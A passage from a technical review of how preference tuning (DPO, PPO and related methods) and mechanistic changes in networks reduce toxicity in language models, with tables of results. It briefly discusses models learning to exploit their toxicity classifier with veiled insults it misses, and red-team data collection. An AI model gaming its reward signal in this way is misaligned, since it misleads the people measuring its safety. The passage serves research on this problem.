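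Training on clean documents made Gehman and colleagues' GPT-2 less toxic, but the model wrote without a prompt in that test, so a shift towards clean text was enough to reduce toxicity. An RTP-LX prompt may already contain several insults, and a model can get better at writing clean documents without learning how to respond to insults.

### How both findings can be true

The two results don't conflict, because Jain and colleagues compared algorithms that can all learn from bad examples, while Neplenbroek and colleagues compared DPO with a method that imitates only good ones.

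The datasets matter too. DPO reduced toxicity substantially with Lee and colleagues' pairs but hardly at all with the Anthropic data. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, the non-toxic text is always preferred, so the most obvious thing for a model to learn is to avoid toxicity. Most of the Anthropic pairs contain no toxic response, and helpfulness often determines which response is preferred. The models and tests differed as well, but this contrast makes it risky to describe DPO as a detoxification method without specifying the training data.

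No one has yet compared DPO, IPO, KTO and PPO on preference pairs about toxicity, with the same starting model and similar drift from it. That comparison would settle the question most directly. The small differences on general preference data are not a serious test of the prediction that DPO and PPO perform alike near their shared optimum.

### Better pairs and fresh samples

Xu and colleagues examined how much the choice of preference pairs matters and what happens when a model learns from its own new responses. They measured safety, not toxicity, so a polite answer to a dangerous request counts as a failure. But their experiment separates factors that the toxicity studies combine.

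The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model instruction-tuned on Alpaca, a public dataset. For preference tuning, they used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 pairs of responses with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. If both responses in a pair were safe, they preferred the more helpful one, and otherwise the safer one. They scored the results with two models published with SafeRLHF. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to Beaver, a model that SafeRLHF's makers had released.

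| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instruction tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| SFT on safe responses, then one round of DPO on new samples | 86.7% | −3.22 |
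| The same, after four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

With the same loss function, DPO's safety rate ranged from 55.4% to 95.8%, depending on the starting model and the preference pairs. The extra SFT made the model's own responses more like those in the dataset, which raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. In the toxicity experiment, SFT on preferred texts alone increased toxicity, but here SFT used safe answers to the kind of request that the researchers later tested, and DPO followed it.

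Removing the pairs with two unsafe responses raised both safety and helpfulness. Training on such a pair still rewards an unsafe response for being less unsafe than the other. Removing the pairs with two safe responses raised safety further, because each remaining pair contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. But helpfulness fell sharply, because the model had learned to prefer useful answers from the removed pairs. The pairs that best reduce one kind of bad output may therefore be poor training data for everything else.

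The model trained with DPO became almost perfectly safe when Xu and colleagues repeatedly generated new responses and used a reward model to label them. This supports the theoretical argument for sampling during training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the labels also came from a different source and training continued for several rounds.

Xu and colleagues found that PPO matched repeated DPO on safety and did far better on helpfulness. The result was similar with the original 7B Llama model. SFT alone reached a safety rate of 46.5%, DPO 93.1%, PPO 98.6% and repeated DPO 100%, and only PPO scored above Beaver on helpfulness. The study did not report fluency or diversity in this test, so only the helpfulness scores indicate whether the safety gains made the output worse in other ways.

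The makers of the training data also supplied the judges, which is one reason for caution. Xu and colleagues did not use these judges in training, but PPO and repeated DPO both used a separate reward model. If that model made some of the same mistakes as the judges, the scores could favour both methods over ordinary DPO.

Results also depend on how an algorithm is implemented. Xu and colleagues recommend a version of PPO with large batches of training examples and a reference model that slowly follows the model in training, which lets the model change more than a fixed reference would. On the Anthropic conversations, these and one other change raised PPO's average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718. They made a large difference in programming, where the model started with a success rate of 38.6% on introductory problems. PPO without the changes lowered that rate to 18.0%, while PPO with all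 three raised it to 44.4%.

A training method can give better general results without reducing toxicity, because a judge can prefer a response for many reasons unrelated to rudeness. On the Anthropic data, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. *More RLHF, More Trust?* used a subset of that dataset and found no clear difference in toxicity between the two algorithms.

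### The experiments by what they varied

None of the four studies includes GRPO, SimPO or ORPO. GRPO, like PPO, learns from newly generated responses, while SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model, so the results for PPO and DPO may not apply to these methods. The table groups the existing comparisons by the main difference between the methods. The figures for Neplenbroek and colleagues are changes in EMT from the untuned model.

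| Main difference | Comparison | Toxicity or safety | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss function | DPO, IPO and KTO on TinyLlama (Jain and colleagues) | Average toxicity 0.299 to 0.301 | None measured |
| Loss function, possibly sampling | DPO, KTO and PPO in Archangel (Jain and colleagues) | Average toxicity 0.266 to 0.292 | None measured |
| Loss function and sampling | PPO and DPO after the same SFT (*More RLHF, More Trust?*) | Slight fall after both, negligible net change from the base model | Less varied output after both |
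| Bad examples absent or present | SFT on preferred texts and DPO on pairs (Neplenbroek and colleagues) | SFT: up by 0.03 to 0.08. DPO: down by 0.05 to 0.22 | SFT: less diversity, worse answers. DPO: less fluency in some models |
| Sampling between rounds, new labels | DPO on fixed pairs and four rounds of DPO on new samples (Xu and colleagues) | 71.8% and 99.9% safe | Helpfulness −1.62 and −2.96 |
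| Loss function, with new samples for both | Four rounds of DPO and PPO, both after SFT on safe responses (Xu and colleagues) | 99.9% and 99.6% safe | Helpfulness −2.96 and 4.47 |

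## What the feedback contains and who gives it

Jain and colleagues suggested that preference data may affect toxicity more than the choice of algorithm does. Results for DPO support this. In separate studies, DPO reduced toxicity when models were trained on pairs about toxicity but hardly changed it when they were trained on general conversations. Xu and colleagues also made a DPO model's responses much safer just by leaving out some of its preference pairs.

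### What different pairs teach

Suppose a user asks how to get a neighbour to stop playing loud music at night. One response explains how to keep a record of the noise and where to complain, but also insults the neighbour. The other is courteous but only suggests talking to him.

A rater who judges helpfulness will probably prefer the first response. Preference tuning then makes practical advice more likely and, to some extent, insults too. A rater who judges harmlessness will probably prefer the second response, so the model learns to be both courteous and vague. In a pair designed to reduce toxicity, both responses would give much the same advice and only one would contain the insult, so the main thing the model can learn is to avoid insults.

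General helpfulness data affects toxicity only to the extent that raters penalize rude responses, and many pairs contain no rudeness. Harmlessness data addresses bad responses directly, but "harm" also covers things like dangerous instructions, so a model can become more harmless without becoming less toxic. Pairs rated for toxicity give the clearest signal about it, but they don't teach the model to be useful.

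### Human feedback on harmlessness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) describes feedback from crowdworkers who held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between its responses. For the helpfulness dataset, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful response. For the harmlessness dataset, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. Harmlessness training treats the response they did not pick as the better one.

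*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes in more detail how such conversations came about. The researchers instructed participants to get an assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", let them choose their own topics, and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. This protected the participants, but the kinds of abuse they preferred to avoid may be rare in the data, which would leave preference tuning with few examples to learn from.

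Each conversation continued from the response the crowdworkers picked. Because they picked the more harmful response in the harmlessness conversations, those tended to get worse as they went on, while the helpfulness conversations tended to get better. Anthropic's researchers believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have crowdworkers mostly pick the response that improves the conversation.

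A likely reason for the difficulty is that the harmlessness data rarely includes a good early response that calms a hostile exchange. By the later turns, the model has already written something harmful, and the paired responses are only different ways of continuing from there. Unlike polite requests for help, though, these conversations contain the kind of hostile context in which toxic output is most likely.

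### AI feedback guided by written principles

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human feedback on harmlessness with feedback from a language model that applies a list of written principles. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful responds to prompts meant to provoke harmful output. It then criticises its response using one of the principles and rewrites it. The researchers collected four revisions for each of these prompts, added helpful responses to other prompts, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the result. In the second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better of two responses, and its choices serve as the harmlessness feedback for reinforcement learning.

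The first stage alone made the pretrained model more helpful and more harmless. The resulting model was more harmless than one trained with human feedback on helpfulness only, but less harmless than one trained with human feedback on both qualities, and it was less helpful than either of them.

This first stage is supervised fine-tuning without bad examples, the method that raised toxicity in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments. The training texts probably explain much of the difference in results. Anthropic's examples show good responses to prompts meant to provoke bad ones, whereas Neplenbroek and colleagues used polite continuations of encyclopedia articles and inoffensive news comments. However, the two studies measured different things, so the improvement in harmlessness doesn't necessarily mean that toxicity fell.

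Anthropic measured harmlessness with a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained only on human comparisons. The test therefore evaluated AI feedback against a human standard, but one that combined toxicity with every other kind of harm.

Human judgements of harmlessness also depend on the instructions given to the raters. For this study, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtfully harmless responses to merely evasive ones. The researchers suspect that this lowered the score of the model trained on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness, and raised the score of the model trained only on helpfulness. A change in instructions can therefore narrow the gap between two models' scores even if the models stay the same.

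*HRLAIF* (2024) measured the effect of AI feedback on toxicity, using roughly 6,500 ToxiGen prompts about minority groups and the classifier made for that dataset. Before preference tuning, 1.84% of the model's responses were toxic. After 360 training steps, the rate was 0.76% with basic AI feedback and 0.61% with the paper's modified version.

These rates correspond to about 120, 49 and 40 toxic responses. The fall from 120 to 49 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 49 and 40 could easily be. The paper also compares the lowest rate each version reached at any point in training, 0.61% for the basic version and 0.31% for the modified one. Choosing those points after seeing the test results makes both figures lower than a developer could expect in practice. Since both versions used AI feedback, the experiment can't show whether human raters would have done better.

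### Two versions of Gemma

Jain and colleagues compared human and AI feedback using two tuned versions of Google's Gemma 7B. Google trained gemma-7b-it on human preferences, while a team at Hugging Face trained zephyr-7b-gemma on AI preferences. The model trained on AI feedback was less toxic in English, and the one trained on human feedback was less toxic in the other languages tested.

The source of the feedback is only one of several differences between these models. Hugging Face used DPO, while Google used reinforcement learning with a reward model. The two developers also chose their own instruction data, prompts and responses. Any of these choices could have produced the gap in English. The reversal in other languages also suggests that the source of the feedback isn't the only factor, since the same two sets of raters supplied the feedback in both cases.

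Jain and colleagues put more weight on the English result because both models learned only from English preferences. They suggest that DPO may have weakened zephyr-7b-gemma's abilities in other languages and so made it more toxic in them. That is possible, but DPO on English data doesn't always have this effect. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that it lowered toxicity in 16 other languages.

In a better test, people and a language model would label the same pairs of responses. Researchers could then train two copies of one model with the same algorithm, one on each set of labels.

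Even this test would need a suitable judge. Jain and colleagues point out that AI ratings of toxicity are probably closer to Perspective API's scores than to people's judgments, which are more nuanced and subjective. A model trained on AI feedback could then get a lower Perspective score without seeming any less rude to people. They also warn that datasets curated with models may contain too little veiled toxicity. Scoring the output with Llama Guard wouldn't remove this doubt, because Llama Guard is also a language model. Human raters would be a more independent check.

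### A score for each sentence

Most preference data records only which response is better overall. If a long response contains one insult, the model has to learn from many examples that the insult was the problem. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether more precise feedback would help.

"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" reports a toxicity experiment in which a large version of GPT-2 was trained with PPO on prompts from the dataset of Gehman and colleagues. The feedback came from Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier, rather than from human raters. One version of the model received a single reward at the end of each response, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score of the whole text. The other received a reward after every sentence, equal to the score of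 the text before that sentence minus the score of the text including it.

Suppose a response has three sentences, the second of which contains an insult, and its toxicity score is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. If an empty text scores 0, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1, so the second sentence gets the largest penalty. With one reward for the whole response, the model would receive 0.4 at the end and no information about which sentence caused the problem.

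The three sentence rewards add up to −0.6, which is the whole-response reward of 0.4 minus 1. The same relation holds for any response, because the intermediate scores cancel. If PPO gives later rewards the same weight as earlier ones, both versions therefore favour the same responses and have the same optimum. They differ in how easily the model can learn from the reward.

The table shows results on the test prompts, averaged over three training runs. Toxicity is expected maximum toxicity (EMT) over four continuations of up to 48 tokens per prompt. Wu and colleagues measured perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2, and lower values suggest more fluent text. GeDi and DExperts are earlier methods that steer a model's choice of words as it generates text.

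| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before tuning | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, one reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence rewards lowered toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for whole-response rewards. The text stayed almost as fluent as before, and its diversity barely changed. Toxicity also fell much faster during training with sentence rewards. If both versions share an optimum, much longer training might narrow the gap. The main drawback was the extra computation, because Wu and colleagues had to query Perspective several times for each response.

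In a second experiment, human annotators gave precise feedback on long answers to factual questions, marking irrelevant passages, false statements and missing information. This took about six minutes per question, roughly as long as comparing whole responses, and the annotators agreed with one another more often. A reward model trained on overall preferences predicted the annotators' choices only 57.2% of the time, while one trained on completeness alone was right 70.9% of the time. When long responses contain several kinds of fault, an overall preference seems to be a poor guide to any one of them. The same problem could limit what models learn about toxicity from general preference data, but this experiment didn't measure toxicity.

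### Training and testing with the same classifier

Wu and colleagues used Perspective both to train their models and to test them. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024), which adds a language model's critique to the training feedback, did the same in its toxicity experiment. With this design, the test can't detect any kind of toxicity that the training feedback missed.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are toxic, and the classifier detects 80% of them. If training removes every response that the classifier detects, measured toxicity falls from 8% to zero, but about 2% of responses are still toxic. That share could grow if the model replaces open insults with veiled ones that the classifier misses, and measured toxicity would still be zero.

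For this reason, the drop from 0.192 to 0.081 mainly shows that PPO lowered the Perspective score. Comparing the two PPO versions is fairer because both trained on the same classifier, but a model that learns faster from a classifier may also learn faster to exploit its mistakes. The comparison with GeDi and DExperts is less fair because Wu and colleagues did not train those methods directly on the test score.

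Testing with a different classifier reduces the problem only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Two classifiers trained on the same comments may miss the same veiled insults.

### Choosing which updates to keep

Feedback that is useful on average can also include training examples that push the model in the wrong direction. In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to leave out such examples during training. They tested it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open base model with 2.7 billion parameters, using prompts from Gehman and colleagues' dataset. They compared it with standard PPO and used a hate-speech classifier from Facebook to supply the reward.

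The method compares two directions of change in the network. The first is the gradient gᵢ, the direction used to train on response i. The second is the gradient g*, which describes how to improve on a chosen target. A small training step of size η on response i changes the target loss by approximately

−η · ⟨gᵢ, g*⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree. If it is negative, training on that response would make the target loss worse, so the method drops the response from the update. The model still learns from the remaining responses with the full PPO objective, including the penalty for drift.

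Hu and colleagues compared three versions of this filter. An existing method called IIF selects responses once per round of PPO. The "global" version selects them again at every small training step. The "layer-wise" version also selects them separately for each layer of the network, because a response that is useful for training one layer may be harmful for another.

They also tried two targets: the expected reward, estimated directly from the classifier's scores, and PPO's own training loss. When the target was the expected reward, estimated from new responses to separate prompts, average toxicity fell from 6.98% with standard PPO to 1.71% with IIF, 0.84% with the global version and 0.68% with the layer-wise version. These figures are averages of a classifier's toxicity probability over 500 held-out prompts and five training runs.

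The gains were small when the target was PPO's training loss. When the researchers estimated this target from the same responses the model was training on, the global and layer-wise versions ended at 5.3% and 5.2%. When they approximated the inner products to reduce computation, the two versions ended at 6.2% and 7.4%, so even these small gains were not reliable.

The small effect makes sense because standard PPO already optimizes its training loss. Keeping only the responses that improve that loss can remove some noise, and it did speed up training at first, but it doesn't give the model a better goal. Hu and colleagues regard PPO's loss as a stable but biased substitute for the reward. The loss depends on a learned estimate of expected reward, and it is calculated from rewards that include the drift penalty. The expected-reward target leaves out both, so it can identify responses that improve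 PPO's loss without making the output less toxic.

Hu and colleagues reduced toxicity roughly tenfold by selecting among the model's own responses, while keeping the reward classifier and the PPO objective the same. The method worked about as well when they estimated the expected reward from the training responses themselves, without additional prompts. One could call this selection a change in the data or a change in the algorithm, so the result also makes the contrast between the two less clear.

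The researchers scored the final models with four classifiers to check that the gains didn't depend on a single one. With the expected-reward target, the global and layer-wise versions were about ten times less toxic than standard PPO on all four. On toxic-bert, for example, standard PPO scored 0.85% and the filtered models scored less than 0.1%.

The four classifiers used as judges are less independent than they may appear. One also supplied the reward. The one behind the 6.98% figure was built for Danish, although the continuations are in English. The other two are English classifiers, but both were trained on Jigsaw's comment data and may make the same mistakes. Adding them still gives a better test than using the reward classifier alone, because an improvement that relied only on the reward classifier's mistakes would probably not have shown up so clearly on these two.

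The toxicity experiment did not measure fluency or diversity. It is hard to continue half of a toxic sentence without any hint of toxicity, so with scores this close to zero, it is unclear what the filtered models wrote instead. The drift penalty discourages nonsense but may not prevent short or evasive continuations.

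## What changes inside the network

A toxicity score measures only a model's output, so two tuned models can have the same score even if one can no longer produce an insult and the other still can but rarely does. To tell such cases apart, researchers compare the numbers inside each network before and after tuning.

### How a layer affects the next word

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the total with a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the tokens that match best get the highest probability.

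Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of units called neurons. If x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP, the MLP adds

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, both learned in training. The key vector determines which inputs trigger the neuron, because kᵢ · x is large when x points in a similar direction to kᵢ. The function f turns this dot product into the activation mᵢ. The neuron then adds its value vector, scaled by mᵢ, to the stream. Newer models such as Llama 3.1 calculate the activation in a slightly more complicated way, but the outputs of their MLPs are still sums of this form.

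A value vector can make particular words more likely. If e is the vector for some token, adding mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream multiplies that token's weight by exp(mᵢ · (e · vᵢ)), before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If e · vᵢ is 2 for a swear word, an activation of 1.5 multiplies the word's weight by about 20, an activation of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.2, and one of −0.1 makes the word slightly less likely. This calculation leaves out later layers, which can strengthen or cancel what the neuron adds.

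### Finding toxic directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained one on GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They fed the model comments from a Jigsaw collection of 561,808 online comments, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, and averaged the last layer's residual stream over each comment. The probe learned a single direction in the space of these averages, and comments further along that direction are more likely to be toxic. It classified 94% of unseen comments correctly.

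This accuracy shows that the residual stream contains information about toxicity, but not that the model uses it when writing. Lee and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the last layer while GPT-2 completed 1,199 prompts that easily provoke toxic text, taken from Gehman and colleagues' dataset. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, so moving along this direction changes what the model writes.

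They then searched the MLPs for neurons whose value vectors point in a similar direction and kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The top vectors promote recognisable groups of words. One in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the layer-19 vector alone lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

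### GPT-2 before and after DPO

Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on the toxicity pairs that Neplenbroek and colleagues later used. The preferred texts are GPT-2's own continuations. Lee and colleagues produced the rejected texts by using the probe to steer GPT-2 towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208.

Tuning hardly changed the weights. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. With the same activations as before, those vectors would have promoted the same words.

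The toxic neurons were less active after DPO, however. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had shifted the residual stream, x, in a consistent direction, which they call an offset. A neuron's activation depends on kᵢ · x, where kᵢ is its key vector, so moving x away from the toxic neurons' key vectors makes those neurons less active even if the key vectors stay the same. On this account, the tuned model avoids the internal states that used to activate toxic neurons.

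The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset, but they still produced it because GPT-2's activation function gives many inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. If a value vector changes by δ and its neuron has an activation of −0.1, the residual stream changes by −0.1δ. Thousands of such contributions add up to a noticeable shift.

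The original model completed the test prompt "You are such a piece of" with an expletive, while the DPO model wrote "work" and then a compliment. The expletive was still the DPO model's third most probable next word, which fits the theoretical prediction that preference tuning makes toxic responses rarer but still possible.

### Suppressing a capacity and removing it

Removing a model's capacity to produce toxic text would mean changing its weights until no ordinary input made it produce such text. Suppressing that capacity leaves the relevant weights in place but makes them less active.

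Lee and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's capacity for toxic text remained after DPO, so further training might bring it back into use.

The unchanged value vectors are good evidence for suppression in this model, but they don't prove that suppressing the toxic neurons caused most of the drop in toxicity. DPO changed the whole residual stream, and lower activation in 128 neurons is only one result of that change.

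### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much the toxic neurons contributed. They applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium and the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, using the existing pairs, and trained a separate probe for each model. Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study, also co-wrote this paper.

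Researchers have used activation patching to test how direct preference optimization (DPO) reduces toxicity. While the untuned model generates text, they replace the activations of chosen neurons with values from the tuned model and leave the rest of the network alone. If DPO works by lowering activation in toxic neurons, patching those neurons should reduce toxicity almost as much as DPO does.

The team patched the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. The table gives average toxicity on the 1,199 prompts, this time measured with Detoxify. The last column is the drop in toxicity from patching as a share of the drop from DPO.

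| Model | Untuned | Toxic neurons patched | DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

The paper's appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which would raise its share to 18%. A stricter definition counts only neurons that clearly promote toxic words, which leaves 59 in GPT-2, 14 in Mistral, 7 in Llama and 3 in Gemma. These neurons account for 20% of the effect in GPT-2 and at most 2% in the other models.

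The toxic neurons still have a disproportionately large effect. In Mistral, 256 neurons, about 0.06% of the total, account for a sixth of the reduction in toxicity. But in all four models, most of the reduction comes from outside the toxic neurons. The original explanation also fits GPT-2 better than any of the newer models, so studying only GPT-2 would lead researchers to overstate how much toxic neurons matter in general.

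Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. The average shift ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.7% in Mistral. They calculated how much each neuron adds to the residual stream in the probe's direction, before and after DPO. This contribution fell in 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and rose in the others. The decreases outweighed the increases, so the MLPs' output moved away from toxicity.

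Both studies find that DPO makes tiny changes throughout the network, but they differ on how these changes reduce toxicity. Lee and colleagues argue that the changes combine to keep a small set of toxic neurons from becoming active. The later study finds that this accounts for a minor part of the effect, and that the many small shifts mostly reduce toxicity without going through those neurons.

Small changes in weights can have large side effects. DPO raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 7 to about 15, meaning the model became clearly worse at predicting that text. One possible reason is that the preferred continuations in the training pairs came from GPT-2, a much weaker model.

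### Why the published shares differ

Yang's group had earlier published other figures. The workshop paper *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) attributed 31.8% of the reduction to less active toxic neurons. Another version, *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), put the share at 4.9%. Both figures measure movement in the probe's direction inside the network, whereas the range of 2.5% to 24% measures how toxic the model's text was after patching.

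Even within one model, the share of DPO's effect attributed to toxic neurons depends heavily on the measure. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, patching 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2 lowered the Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.404, a drop equal to 20% of DPO's effect. This is close to the team's 2025 figure of 24%, which came from patching twice as many neurons and using another classifier. Patching only the 36 toxic neurons that had positive activations before DPO produced 18% of the effect. Yet toxic neurons whose positive activations had fallen accounted for only 4.9% of the movement in the probe's direction.

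These results are compatible because a neuron can affect the output both by adding to the residual stream directly and by changing what later layers add. Measuring movement in the probe's direction captures only the direct contribution, while patching captures both.

This doesn't explain the gap between 31.8% and 4.9%, since both come from the first kind of measurement. The two percentages may be shares of different totals. The 4.9% appears to be a share of all the decreases, without subtracting the increases in other neurons. A net total would be smaller, so the toxic neurons' share would be larger. By every figure, toxic neurons account for less than a third of DPO's effect.

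### Four groups of neurons

A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by its alignment. Alignment measures how far the neuron's value vector points in the probe's direction, and is negative if it points the opposite way. Activation can also be positive or negative, so Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution decreased into four groups, based on the signs of the two factors. The table uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic.

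| Alignment | Activation before DPO | What DPO did | Example of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (+0.5) | Positive | Lowered the activation | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.00 → 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.90 |
| Toxic (+0.5) | Negative | Made it more negative | 0.5 × −0.10 = −0.05 → 0.5 × −0.12 = −0.06 |
| Anti-toxic (−0.5) | Positive | Raised the activation | −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.20 → −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.30 |
| Anti-toxic (−0.5) | Negative | Made it less negative | −0.5 × −0.10 = 0.05 → −0.5 × −0.08 = 0.04 |

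Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only neurons in the first row. It leaves out neurons with negative activations, which make up about half of all MLP neurons in the three larger models and 87% in GPT-2.

To test the groups, Yang and colleagues patched them into the untuned models one after another. Toxicity fell with each addition:

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
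|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxic, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Also anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Also toxic, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| All four groups | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Patching can beat DPO probably because it leaves out the neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model, for example from 0.488 to 0.686 in Gemma.

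The experiment is strong evidence that shifts outside the toxic neurons can reduce toxicity, but weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct parts of a mechanism. Because the value vectors barely changed, a toxic-aligned neuron could be included in a group only if its activation fell, and an anti-toxic one only if its activation rose. The orderly pattern in the groups therefore follows from how the researchers selected the neurons.

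Random shifts would produce similar groups. About half of all neurons would move in the helpful direction by chance, and patching only those would probably lower toxicity. In Llama, each group contains between 24% and 26% of the selected neurons, which is close to what chance predicts. Yang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between a neuron's alignment and the shift in its activation, and describe the shifts as largely random. But a very slight tendency can add up to a clear effect over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which may be how DPO works here.

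### What an intervention can show

Changing a neuron and observing less toxic text shows that the neuron can influence toxicity, but not that training reduced toxicity by changing it. For instance, subtracting the probe's direction from GPT-2's last layer had nearly the same effect as DPO, but DPO made small changes in every layer.

Patching is more informative because the new activations come from the tuned model, but Yang and colleagues set each patched neuron to its average activation over many prompts. A neuron's activation normally varies from word to word, so holding half of the neurons constant might itself affect toxicity. Setting the same neurons to their pre-DPO averages would show how large this effect is.

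The effects of different neurons also don't simply add up. In Mistral, patching 256 toxic-aligned neurons lowered toxicity to 0.455, but patching the roughly 71,000 neurons in the first of the four groups lowered it only to 0.502. A statement such as "toxic neurons explain 16.5% of the effect" therefore describes the result of one intervention, and the other 83.5% is not a measured contribution from the remaining neurons.

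A complementary test would start with the DPO model and restore the toxic neurons' activations to their values before tuning. This would show how much the lower toxicity depends on the changes in those neurons, given all the other changes. Patching the neurons' tuned activations into the untuned model shows how much those changes reduce toxicity by themselves, and the two results can differ.

Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without training. They selected the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe and changed each activation by 1%, in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, matching or beating DPO in every model. The method still worked, though somewhat less well, when they replaced the probe with the difference between the vectors for five swear words and five friendly words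 such as "thanks".

This result confirms that small, widespread changes are enough to reduce toxicity. But the edits don't reproduce what DPO does, because they all push toward lower toxicity, while nearly half of the shifts after DPO push toward higher toxicity. The edits also made Llama's continuations match the wording of real Wikipedia sentences less closely, with the score falling from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

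All of these measurements depend on the probe, whose single direction may combine several kinds of toxicity that the network represents separately. When Yang and colleagues split the toxic value vectors of GPT-2 into three main directions, one corresponded to strong swear words, another to milder insults and a third to sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors aligned positively with at least one of these directions and negatively with another. The researchers took this as a reason to keep the single probe, since such mixed alignments make it hard to call a neuron toxic or anti-toxic. But 75% of vectors would also be mixed if the three signs were random, so most neurons may have no particular connection with toxicity.

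The probe, the training data and the scoring are connected. The GPT-2 probe guided the generation of the toxic continuations that all four models were trained to avoid, and both Detoxify and the probes were trained on Jigsaw's comment data. The experiments may therefore show how DPO reduces the kind of obvious abuse found in online comments, but not how it affects veiled contempt.

### Other methods of tuning

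Researchers know the mechanism mainly for DPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that similar groups of neurons may exist in models tuned by supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, but they leave testing this to later work.

Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO makes small, widespread changes because it penalizes drift from the original model, which supervised fine-tuning usually does not. If they are right, PPO should resemble DPO, and supervised fine-tuning could make larger changes in fewer places. An earlier study of fine-tuning on artificial tasks found that the changes were concentrated in the last layers.

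The training settings could also explain why the changes were so small. Lee and colleagues used a very low learning rate, one millionth, and a short run. Yang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher but added a separate penalty for drift, tuned for each model to preserve text quality. Both setups favour small changes whatever the loss function, so a fair comparison of how different methods change the network would also need to match the amount of drift.

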